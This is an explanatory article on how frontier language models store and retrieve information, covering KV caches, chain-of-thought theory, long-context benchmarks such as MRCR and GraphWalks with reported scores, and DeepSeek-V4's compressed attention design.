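# Memory and reasoning in frontier AI models: how far recall and processing efficiency have improved, and how much of the gain is reasoning

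## What memory and reasoning mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer.

Frontier models now work over documents and conversation histories of more than a million tokens, and they solve problems that models a year earlier could not. These gains could come from models getting better at finding and using information they already had, or at working out information they did not have. Telling these two changes apart starts with knowing where a model can hold information.

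### Where a model holds information

A language model's most basic memory is its weights, the billions of numbers that define the network. Training adjusts them until the network predicts its training text well, and in the process they absorb much of what the text contained: the height of Everest, the endings of French verbs, the method for solving a linear equation. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights without information from the prompt. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out some drawbacks of this kind of memory in *AI Meets Brain*. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about later events. They also encode facts as probabilities rather than records, which leaves a model prone to plausible falsehoods where it has little evidence.

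The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. It holds the user's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far, including everything the model has written. In-context recall is finding and using information in the window. For example, a model uses in-context recall to find the notice period in a contract the user has just pasted in, but parametric knowledge to name the capital of Peru. The window has a maximum length, and a new session starts without the contents of the old one.

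Information can also be stored outside the model, in files. This depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it keeps and which tools it can use. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes agents that write notes to a file and load them back into the window later. It also describes compaction, in which the harness replaces the long history with a shorter summary when the window is nearly full, so the work can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

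Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, gives the example of a research agent that reads eight long reviews of laboratory organisms and establishes, in its first session, that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate. Compaction can preserve that finding for the rest of the session if the summary is good, but the agent needs a note on disk to have it in the next session. Neither compaction nor notes change the model's weights, so the same model can do better or worse on a long task depending on the harness.

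### Attention and the KV cache

In the text "Maria put the letter in the drawer. An hour later she opened the", a good guess at the next token depends on "drawer", several tokens back. The model uses that earlier word through an operation called attention, which, at each token, gives some earlier tokens more weight than others.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the keys like labels on a row of folders, and the values like the contents of the folders. The model takes the dot product of the current token's query with every available key and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, which gives one score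 per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The output is an average of the values, weighted by these shares. If the key of "drawer" fits the query well, the value of "drawer" makes up most of that average. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes the matching rules by hand.

To process each new token, a language model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. It stores these in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which fills the cache. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and at each layer it adds one key and one value to the cache and compares the new query with the cached keys. In the standard design, a model with 60 layers stores 120 vectors for each token, or 120 million for a prompt of a million tokens. The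 cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and for long texts it becomes the largest use of memory in running the model. The number of comparisons over a whole prompt grows with the square of its length. A design with a smaller cache or fewer comparisons makes processing more efficient, which is different from improving reasoning.

Researchers have not agreed on names for these kinds of memory. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that "memory" refers to quite different mechanisms, and they exclude both the pretrained weights and the harness's notes from their survey. They class the KV cache as implicit, short-term memory. Liang and colleagues call it working memory, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes it as parametric memory, together with the weights. Sorting memory by where it is held (weights, context window or outside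 files) avoids most of the confusion. The KV cache then belongs with the context window, since it is the form in which the network holds the window's contents.

### Why written steps add computation

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. It is not obvious why a trace should improve the answer, since the same model generates both and the trace adds no outside information.

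In a model with 60 layers, each token passes through the same 60 layers whether the question is 2 + 2 or a hard chess endgame. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so a single pass allows only about 60 sequential rounds of computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes depth as the upper bound on serial computation. Attention does not remove this limit, because it lets a layer use information from other tokens but never sends a result from the last layer back to the first. Writing a token does send a result back, because the token joins the text and enters the first layer on the next pass, which can then build on the previous one. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to 60,000 sequential rounds.

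Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model is given a written list of 300 swaps. To name the ball's final position immediately, the model has to process the whole sequence within its fixed number of layers. With a trace, it can write down the position after each swap, which makes each step trivial. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares the intermediate token to a recurrent state, a running record that the next step uses. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares these tokens to variables in a program. In both comparisons, the trace is memory as well as computation because it puts intermediate results into the context window, where attention can reach them.

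*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems about which problems idealized transformers can solve with and without a trace. These transformers have a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without a trace, they can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. If the trace's length can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, one standard variant can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the trace grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

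Complexity theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Theorems of this type also show only that some setting of the weights can do the computation, and training may not find that setting. The extra steps don't have to be words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything down.

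### Base models, reinforcement learning and pass@k

A base model has been pretrained on text but not yet trained further for tasks. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions if that is how such a page would usually continue. Developers then train it further, and for mathematics and programming they rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several answers to a problem, a program checks them against the known result or runs them through tests, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

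The simplest form of this training scores only the finished answer, giving a single reward at the last token and none before it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as outcome-level reward. A sound derivation therefore receives the same score as a flawed one that happens to reach the same number.

To measure what a model can do at all, as against what it does reliably, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent sample. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

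1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p that one sample solves a problem is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 samples solves it is 63%. If p is zero, taking more samples doesn't help. The benchmark score for k samples is the average, over all problems, of the chance that at least one sample is correct, and the ranking of two models can flip as k grows. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every k, while a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem scores 10% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 32.

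Guessing can score well when k is high, though. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing reaches 94% at k = 10. So pass@k is informative mainly when guessing is unlikely to succeed. The formula also gives the chance that a batch of k training samples contains at least one correct answer to reinforce, which is close to zero for a problem far beyond the base model. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

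### Answers, procedures and new combinations

A language model's correct answer can involve both retrieval and reasoning. For example, a model asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can retrieve the answer, 5,050, from its weights, just as it would the height of Everest, because the answer appears on countless web pages. It can also retrieve the formula n(n + 1)/2 and calculate the result for 100. If its weights do not contain the formula, the model could still work out that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 do too, and that there are 50 such pairs. It would then be combining familiar steps in a way that is new to it.

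All three routes end in 5,050, so the answer alone cannot show which one a model took, but changing the problem can. If the sum runs to 137 instead of 100, the stored answer no longer helps, but the formula gives 9,453. If the sum must also leave out the multiples of 7, the formula alone is not enough, because the model has to apply it again to those multiples and subtract their total of 1,330 to get 8,123.

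The boundaries between memory and reasoning are not sharp, and researchers draw them in different places. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of a token sequence, which typically works only when changes to the wording are small, and places another category, comprehension, between memorization and reasoning. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which a question near 0.5 may well need both recall and reasoning. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, sets a strict standard for new combinations of skills, requiring that the skills merge and not counting the use of one after the other. The subtraction trick above would probably fail that standard. The trick is new only if the training text did not contain it, which outsiders can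 seldom check.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes retrieving an answer from applying a procedure by how the model depends on its training documents. When asked for (7 − 4) × 7, a model that retrieves the answer would depend strongly on the few documents that contain it, while a model that applies a procedure would depend a little on each of many documents that work through similar sums with other numbers. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader sense of procedure that includes how to reframe a problem, choose an approach, check a result and backtrack, and it keeps 32 million such entries in a datastore outside the model. A model can therefore retrieve a procedure, like an answer, from its weights, its context window or a file.

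### Telling them apart

Researchers have four kinds of test for distinguishing memory from reasoning. One uses problems that the model cannot have seen, such as the newly built theory of computation exercises in *Beyond Memorization* (2026). This is meant to rule out contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. But a new problem may be an old one with different numbers, in which case the model can't have retrieved the answer but may well have retrieved the procedure.

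Researchers can also alter a familiar problem so that the stored answer becomes wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) changes well-known riddles so that a plain, literal answer is the right one. A model that gives the old answer has probably retrieved it, although it may have misread the question. Such failures are evidence about behavior, but *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cautions that they establish nothing about how a model represents reasoning and recall internally.

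Interfering with the model is more direct. An experimenter can cut, garble or replace the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes, or can disturb the stored knowledge and the internal activity that draws on it. Hong and colleagues, for example, average a model's internal activations over reasoning questions, subtract the average over memory questions, then add the resulting vector to the running computation or remove it. The usual worry is that an answer may change because the intervention broke something unrelated.

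Finally, a trained model can be compared with its own base model, usually by pass@k. If the base model already finds a solution once in 200 samples, further training only made that solution more frequent. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025; GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm) controls the comparison more tightly by choosing the pretraining data. In one condition, the base model is pretrained on two operations only separately, and the test requires them in sequence.

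For forecasting, it matters a great deal whether a model recalls stored answers or applies procedures. Stored answers don't help with new problems, however high the model scored on old ones. Procedures may carry over to cases that nobody has written down, so a gain that comes from them, or from new combinations of them, is better evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

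## Recall from a long prompt: the eight-needle test

The simplest test of in-context recall is the needle in a haystack. A researcher takes a long text, such as a collection of essays, and inserts one unrelated sentence, such as "The night guard keeps the spare key under a blue flowerpot." The model reads the whole text and then has to say where the spare key is. The researcher varies the length of the text and the position of the sentence to find where recall fails.

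In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models were considerably less accurate on facts in the middle of a long input, an effect they named "lost in the middle". The effect has since faded, at least for easy questions. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Google researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the company's smaller models, answered needle questions very accurately wherever the fact appeared, even when the input almost filled the context window. They claim this only for simple factual questions and for that model.

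Simple factual questions are an easy test of recall. Only one sentence in the text is about a spare key, and the question repeats its words, so that sentence's attention keys match the query far better than any others. A harder test needs passages similar enough to the right one that the model has to tell them apart.

### Eight needles and an order

OpenAI publishes such a test, called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). Google researchers devised the original version. The model reads a long synthetic conversation in which a user requests short pieces of writing, such as a poem about otters, a blog post about otters, or a poem about glaciers, and an assistant supplies them over hundreds of turns. In the eight-needle version, the user makes one of these requests eight times, and the assistant writes a different piece each time. The model must then reproduce a specific one, such as the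 second poem about otters.

"Poem about otters" now matches eight places about equally well. If eight keys tie and nothing else fits, the softmax gives each an eighth of the weight, and the resulting blend of eight poems doesn't help the model copy one. Rough position can't break the tie, because the second otter poem could be anywhere in the conversation. Besides the lookup, the model has to do a little counting to establish that exactly one earlier request was for the same thing. A model with a reasoning trace can do this in writing, by noting the first line of each otter poem in order and then taking the second.

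A program then compares the model's answer with the correct poem and computes a match ratio:

2M / T

Here M is the number of characters in the stretches that the two texts share, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. A perfect copy scores 1. If the correct poem has 900 characters, and the model writes 1,100 characters of which 200 match, the score is 400/2,000, or 20%. The model scores zero if it doesn't begin its answer with a random string given in the final instruction.

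A benchmark score of 74% is therefore an average of ratios. It is slightly higher than the share of conversations the model got right, because a wrong otter poem still earns some credit for wording it shares with the right one. A model that could find all eight poems but could not determine their order would pick correctly one time in eight and score somewhat above 12.5%.

The test's one real strength for separating memory from reasoning is that parametric knowledge doesn't help. A model can't guess the text of an invented poem from its training, so its score depends entirely on using the prompt.

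The test is much harder with more needles. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was the first model to come near 100% with four needles in up to 256,000 tokens. The later GPT-5.4 scored only 79.3% with eight needles in inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

### The scores at up to a million tokens

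OpenAI sorts the test conversations into ranges by length, each twice as long as the one before. The longest, from 512,000 to about a million tokens (512K–1M), is roughly 400,000 to 750,000 words. Most of the scores below come from two OpenAI launch announcements, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 is second-hand, from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a walkthrough of the technical document that Anthropic published with Opus 4.7.

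| Model | Score published | Eight-needle score | Length | Reasoning effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 78.3% | "1M" | not stated | *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 32.2% | 512K–1M | not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 36.6% | 512K–1M | extra high | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 74.0% | 512K–1M | extra high | OpenAI |
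| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 73.8% | 512K–1M | best of any setting | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | 512K–1M | best of any setting | OpenAI |

In the longest range, GPT-5.5 fell 26 points short of a perfect score, and GPT-6 Astra, less than five months later, fell less than 4 points short. In the next range down, 256K–512K, Astra scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points higher than GPT-5.5 in that range (91.5% against 81.5%) but did no better in the longest one.

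GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are about level up to 128K tokens, with GPT-5.4 slightly ahead in three of the five ranges. GPT-5.5 then leads by 8 points at 128K–256K, by 24 at 256K–512K and by 37 at 512K–1M. Since both models could already count otter poems and copy them out in shorter prompts, the gain looks like better access to a long prompt rather than a new ability to reason about it. However, OpenAI does not explain how it achieved the improvement, and longer or more careful reasoning could have contributed.

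Differences of a few points mean little on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% at 64K–128K and 87.5% at 128K–256K. Longer inputs are not easier, so the scores must contain at least that much noise. A jump from 74% to 96% is far too large for noise to explain.

Comparing scores across laboratories is riskier. Google has its own version of MRCR, with different conversations, and for its open Gemma 4 models it reports an average at 128K, which can't be compared with a score for 512K–1M. A score labeled "1M" may or may not cover the same set of problems as OpenAI's longest range. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at one high effort setting, but for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra it took the best score at any setting, which slightly favors them. OpenAI also wrote the test, ran its own models on it and published the results. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered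 AI (HAI), notes that outside evaluators have sometimes measured worse performance than developers reported.

A high score can also be honestly earned but misleading if the developer trained the model on similar conversations. These are easy to generate in any quantity, and a program can grade the answers, so they suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards very well. A model trained on thousands of them would be excellent at finding the second otter poem, but perhaps not as good at finding the relevant clause in a merger agreement. Nothing in OpenAI's announcements indicates that it trained a model this way, but outsiders can't rule it out.

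The highest scores don't always apply to the product a person is using. GPT-5.5 had a million-token window for developers who called it directly, but only a 400K-token window in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so Codex users couldn't give it inputs from the test's longest range.

### Why Claude Opus 4.7 fell

Recall does not always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described it as a meaningful upgrade with better coding and sharper vision. But it scored much lower on MRCR than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives a fall from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256K tokens, and from 78.3% to 32.2% at a million. OpenAI's comparison table has the same two scores for Opus 4.7, so they are reasonably well supported, but the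 78.3% for Opus 4.6 comes only from the system card walkthrough.

Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that, as he understands it, Opus 4.6 got its score by using a very large thinking budget, in a way that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. A thinking budget is the number of tokens a model may use for its reasoning trace. His explanation fits the walkthrough, which reports that Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 in a mode with 64,000 thinking tokens clearly beats Opus 4.7 at finding several needles in long inputs.

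This explanation fits the structure of the test, because a model with 64,000 tokens to use can list every candidate, check the order and go back if the count is off. If Mowshowitz is right, a good part of the 78.3% came from work the model did after reading, and the score measures recall and reasoning together. But he presents it as his understanding, not as a finding. Testing it would require running both models with the same token budget and seeing how much of the 46-point gap remains. A change in training could also have made Opus 4.7 worse at telling similar passages apart.

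Anthropic has been phasing out MRCR. It says that the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that the company cares more about applying information than about retrieving needles. Its new model, Opus 4.7, did badly on MRCR, which could make the decision look suspicious, but Anthropic published that score and had already left the test out of its report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

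The complaint about distractors seems only half right. Few people need to find the second of eight poems about otters, but many real documents contain near-duplicates whose order matters, such as a contract with six amendments, or an email thread in which the delivery date changes four times and only the last version counts. A model that mixes up the versions will give a wrong answer and support it with a genuine quotation.

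### Following edges: GraphWalks

Anthropic prefers GraphWalks, another of OpenAI's tests. Anthropic listed both tests side by side in an earlier system card. The prompt in GraphWalks is a very long list of edges, which are one-way links between two nodes. The nodes are named with meaningless strings of hexadecimal characters. A toy version might have the edges a3 → 9c, a3 → 41, 9c → e7 and 41 → b0.

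The model answers two kinds of question. In the first, it does a breadth-first search (BFS) from a node, following all outgoing edges one step at a time, and lists the nodes it reaches after a given number of steps. Two steps from a3 lead to e7 and b0. In the second, it lists the parents of a node, meaning every node with an edge into it. The only parent of e7 is 9c.

The answer is a set, so the score is F1, which penalizes both missing nodes and wrong ones. It combines precision P, the share of the listed nodes that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct nodes that the model listed:

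F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are ten correct nodes and the model lists eight nodes, six of them correct, then precision (P) is 75%, recall (R) is 60% and F1 is about 67%.

Finding parents is a lookup with many matches, since the model can search for every edge that ends in e7 without knowing anything else first. A breadth-first search is serial, because the model can't look up the edges of 9c until it has found that a3 leads there. If it misses an edge, it also misses everything further along that path. A model that finds each edge 95% of the time will complete a path of three edges only about 86% of the time.

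The scores below come from OpenAI, Mowshowitz and, for the two newest models, Agentpedia, a site for developers that took them from Anthropic's system card. Claude Mythos 5 is larger than the Opus models.

| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 1M | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 9.4% | 44.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 58.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2% | 72.0% | OpenAI |
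| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 58.6% | – | OpenAI, Mowshowitz |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | – | Agentpedia |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 97.5% | Agentpedia |

Every model with both scores at a million tokens did worse on the search than on finding parents, as one would expect if errors build up along a path. GPT-5.4 is the extreme case, with an F1 of 44.4% on finding parents but only 9.4% on the search.

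Opus 4.7 scored 17 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the search at a million tokens, but 46 points lower on MRCR. (Mowshowitz gives the range for Opus 4.7 as 256K to 1M, so the problems may not be the same.) If Opus 4.7 had simply become worse at reaching distant parts of its prompt, both scores should have dropped. One plausible reason for the difference is that each node in the search has a unique name, so a search for 9c has no near-duplicates to confuse the model, whereas MRCR consists almost entirely of near-duplicates.

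Models rank differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 42 points on MRCR at the longest range but lost to it by 13 points on the search test. Long-context ability therefore includes at least two separate skills, and a buyer who looks at only one score could easily choose the wrong model for the job.

The highest GraphWalks score for very long inputs may belong to a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. NDTV Profit reports that Google announced it on November 18, 2026, with a score of 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. The report doesn't specify whether the score is for the search task, the parents task or an average of the two. It would beat Mythos 5 by 16 points if it is a search score, but would be slightly behind if it is a parents score. The article introduces the figure among "independent evaluations", although it is Google's own.

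GraphWalks involves more reasoning than MRCR, but of a particular type. A model can't have memorized the answers, because the graph exists only in the prompt. But it doesn't have to work out the procedure, which is in every introductory computer science textbook and can be carried out perfectly by a program of about ten lines. A high score shows that a model can apply a procedure it knows to material it has just read, for many steps, without losing its place.

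### Long windows and understanding

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented on Astra's scores that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges. That seems fair for exact recall. A model that scores 100% on eight needles at 256K–512K tokens can find a passage, distinguish it from seven similar ones and copy it out. If such a model gives a poor answer about a document of that length, failure to retrieve the text should no longer be the first explanation considered.

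Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that context windows have grown almost 30-fold a year since mid-2023. The length of input that leading models can handle with 80% accuracy grew even faster, by roughly 250-fold in nine months, on MRCR and on Fiction.liveBench, a test of questions about story plots. The report nevertheless concludes that bigger windows do not bring deeper understanding, and that models accept much longer inputs than they can use.

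The survey's evidence includes LongBench v2, a set of expert-level questions about long texts. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and the best model got 57.7%. Models did better when prompted to reason step by step than when they answered immediately. The human score is a weak baseline because 15 minutes is hardly enough to skim a book, so narrowly beating it doesn't show that a model understands the book. A second study in the survey, by Yu and colleagues, found that models were good at simple lookups but struggled to collect several matching items or apply a condition throughout a very long document. They could do these tasks when guided to check the items one at a time, but this was slow and expensive.

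When a model answers a question about a well-known novel, it may draw on the text in the prompt or on what it learned in training. MRCR avoids this ambiguity by design. In a third study, Yang and colleagues built a measure to separate the two sources, and the rankings shifted considerably, with one model moving from seventh on raw scores to first on long-context ability alone. A good score on tests with realistic documents can therefore come partly from knowledge learned in training, and the model with the most such knowledge isn't necessarily the best at using the prompt.

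All three studies date from 2025, however, and the AI Index describes the field as of early 2026. They predate GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Astra. The weakness Yu and colleagues found looks a lot like poor performance on GraphWalks, where scores have since climbed steeply. The gap may have narrowed, but the evidence for that comes mostly from developers testing their own models on synthetic lists and conversations. Neither kind of test requires a model to identify the relevant parts of a long text on its own.

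Developers have started to report on tasks that do require this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments in which a model has to find the relevant facts across source documents, apply them to a detailed brief and produce a document that meets every requirement. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. Such tasks require more than recall, so a pass rate can't show whether a model that failed missed a fact or found it and drew the wrong conclusion.

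## The cost of reading a million tokens: DeepSeek-V4

Good recall from a million-token prompt is only useful if people can afford to run the model on one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they keep that cost down, but the Chinese company DeepSeek is more open. In April 2026 it released two models that anyone can download, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, both with million-token context windows. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has enough detail for outsiders to redo the arithmetic.

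V4-Pro and V4-Flash are both mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek compares both with an earlier model, V3.2, which uses 37 billion per token.

### The size of an ordinary cache

The memory that a KV cache takes depends on how long its vectors are. Each layer runs many attention operations, or heads, side by side, and in a common design known as grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer has 8 such sets, each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

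2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 0.25 MB per token, or about 246 GB for a million tokens. All users of a model share its weights, but every conversation needs its own cache, so a company that serves a hundred conversations of this length at once needs almost 25 TB.

The model also has to go through all this data for each new token.

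Xu and colleagues estimate that V4's cache at a million tokens is about 2% of the size of a cache with 8 sets of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, which would make it about 5 GB instead of 246 GB. Most of the reduction comes from two new kinds of attention layer.

### Compressed Sparse Attention

A layer with Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) keeps one entry for every four tokens and uses it as both key and value, instead of keeping a separate key and value for every token.

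To build the entry, the layer first computes a candidate vector of 512 numbers for each token, along with 512 scores. At each of the 512 positions, a softmax turns the scores of neighboring tokens into shares. The pooled entry is the weighted sum

entry = Σ sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ

where cⱼ is the candidate vector of token j, sⱼ holds its shares, and ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors number by number. This is more flexible than a plain average, because the shares depend on the tokens. In "the fee is 4,200 dollars", the amount could supply most of the entry and "the" almost none of it. Each entry also draws on the four tokens before its own four, which should help with phrases that cross a boundary.

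A million tokens now make 250,000 entries, which is still a lot for every new token to read. CSA therefore adds a "lightning indexer", a small scoring network that picks out the entries worth reading. It keeps a short index key of 128 numbers for each entry. When a new token t arrives, the indexer gives each earlier entry s the score

I(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ · ReLU(qₕ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is the entry's index key, and qₕ is one of 64 short queries that the indexer computes from the new token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and wₕ is the weight of query h, also computed from the new token. V4-Pro then runs normal attention over the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, while V4-Flash uses the top 512.

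The 1,024 entries stand for 4,096 tokens, or 0.4% of the prompt. The indexer still scores all 250,000 entries, so its work grows with the length of the text. But scoring takes much less compute than full attention because the index keys are short and the arithmetic uses 4-bit numbers.

### Heavily Compressed Attention

A layer with Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) pools 128 tokens into one entry, in much the same way but without the overlap. This reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries, few enough for every new token to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer. However, HCA loses detail because each entry has to represent nearly a hundred words with 512 numbers.

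Pooling makes some recent text unavailable, because a token must not use information from later tokens and so can only use blocks that are already complete. In an HCA layer, for example, the hundredth token of a text would have no complete block to use. Both kinds of layer therefore also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

V4-Pro has 61 layers. The first two use HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an article from the platform that hosts the models, different layers carry different attention patterns, so using one mechanism for all of them would waste capacity. The two mechanisms also have different weaknesses. CSA can pick out a phrase of a few words but misses whatever the indexer fails to select, while HCA covers the whole text but loses fine detail. Because each layer builds on the one before, an HCA layer could detect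 that a distant passage is relevant, and the next CSA layer could then search for the exact words.

That account is plausible, but Xu and colleagues report no comparison with a model that uses only CSA or only HCA. They also acknowledge that the architecture is relatively complex because they kept many components that had worked in preliminary tests. They plan to simplify it.

### Where the savings come from

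The published settings are enough to reconstruct the 2%. In the illustrative model, each layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token. A CSA layer stores 512 numbers for the entry and 128 for its index key, but only once every four tokens. An HCA layer stores 512 numbers once every 128 tokens.

| Layer | Numbers stored per token | Share of the ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 sets of keys and values | 2,048 | 100% |
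| CSA | 160 | 7.8% |
| HCA | 4 | 0.2% |
| Average over V4-Pro's 61 layers | 81 | 3.9% |

DeepSeek then stores most of these numbers in one byte or less instead of two, which nearly halves the total and brings it to about 2%. Almost all of that memory is in the CSA layers, with very little in the HCA layers.

The developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, did a similar calculation. At two bytes per number, they get 9.62 GiB for V4 at a million tokens and 83.9 GiB for a model built like V3.2 (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). V4 therefore needs 11.5% as much as V3.2 before any savings from smaller numbers. This is also arithmetic rather than a measurement, but it agrees well with DeepSeek's own comparison, in which V3.2 is 100%:

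| At one million tokens | Computation per token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

V3.2 was already efficient, as it also had an indexer and read only 2,048 tokens in full. But its indexer scored every token in all 61 layers, which makes 61 million scores for each new token at a million tokens of context. V4-Pro scores 250,000 entries in 30 layers, or 7.5 million scores.

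V4-Pro's total computation falls by less than its scoring does because much of the work doesn't depend on the length of the text. Each token still passes through 49 billion weights, 12 billion more than in V3.2. The 27% figure therefore applies only to very long inputs. On a short question, V4-Pro may well need more computation per token than V3.2.

A smaller cache is also easier to store and reuse. When a new request begins with text that V4 has already processed, such as the same set of contracts, the system can load the pooled entries from disk instead of computing them again. Storing the uncompressed entries for every token would take about eight times as much disk space as storing the pooled ones. DeepSeek's option that uses the least disk space is to store none of the uncompressed entries. To restore them in V4-Pro, the system reprocesses the last 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens, far fewer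 than a million.

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash in September. Its cache takes a quarter as much fast chip memory and an eighth as much disk storage as the previous generation's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the new design, in which layers reuse one another's cached entries and the main cache holds 4-bit numbers. The model also uses 8 billion weights to read a token but 16 billion to write one, which further reduces the computation needed for reading.

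### What compression costs in recall

Pooling can lose information in two ways. A detail such as one digit of an account number may be lost when it is merged with its neighbors, or the indexer may fail to select the entry that contains it. Both problems should lower scores most on a test like MRCR, which includes eight near-identical requests.

Xu and colleagues give V4-Pro 83.5% on a test they label "MRCR 1M". That figure is probably an average over prompts of many lengths, and almost certainly not the score at a million tokens. Hugging Face reads the report's graph of eight-needle scores as above 82% up to 256,000 tokens and only 59% at a million. Similarly, DeepSeek lists 92.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test, far above the 78.3% reported elsewhere for that model at a million tokens and close to its 91.9% at 256,000.

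So the better figure for V4-Pro at full length is 59%. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, but V4-Pro seems to have ranked in the middle of the field in April, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with a cache about one-fiftieth the size of an ordinary one. It is now far behind GPT-6 Astra.

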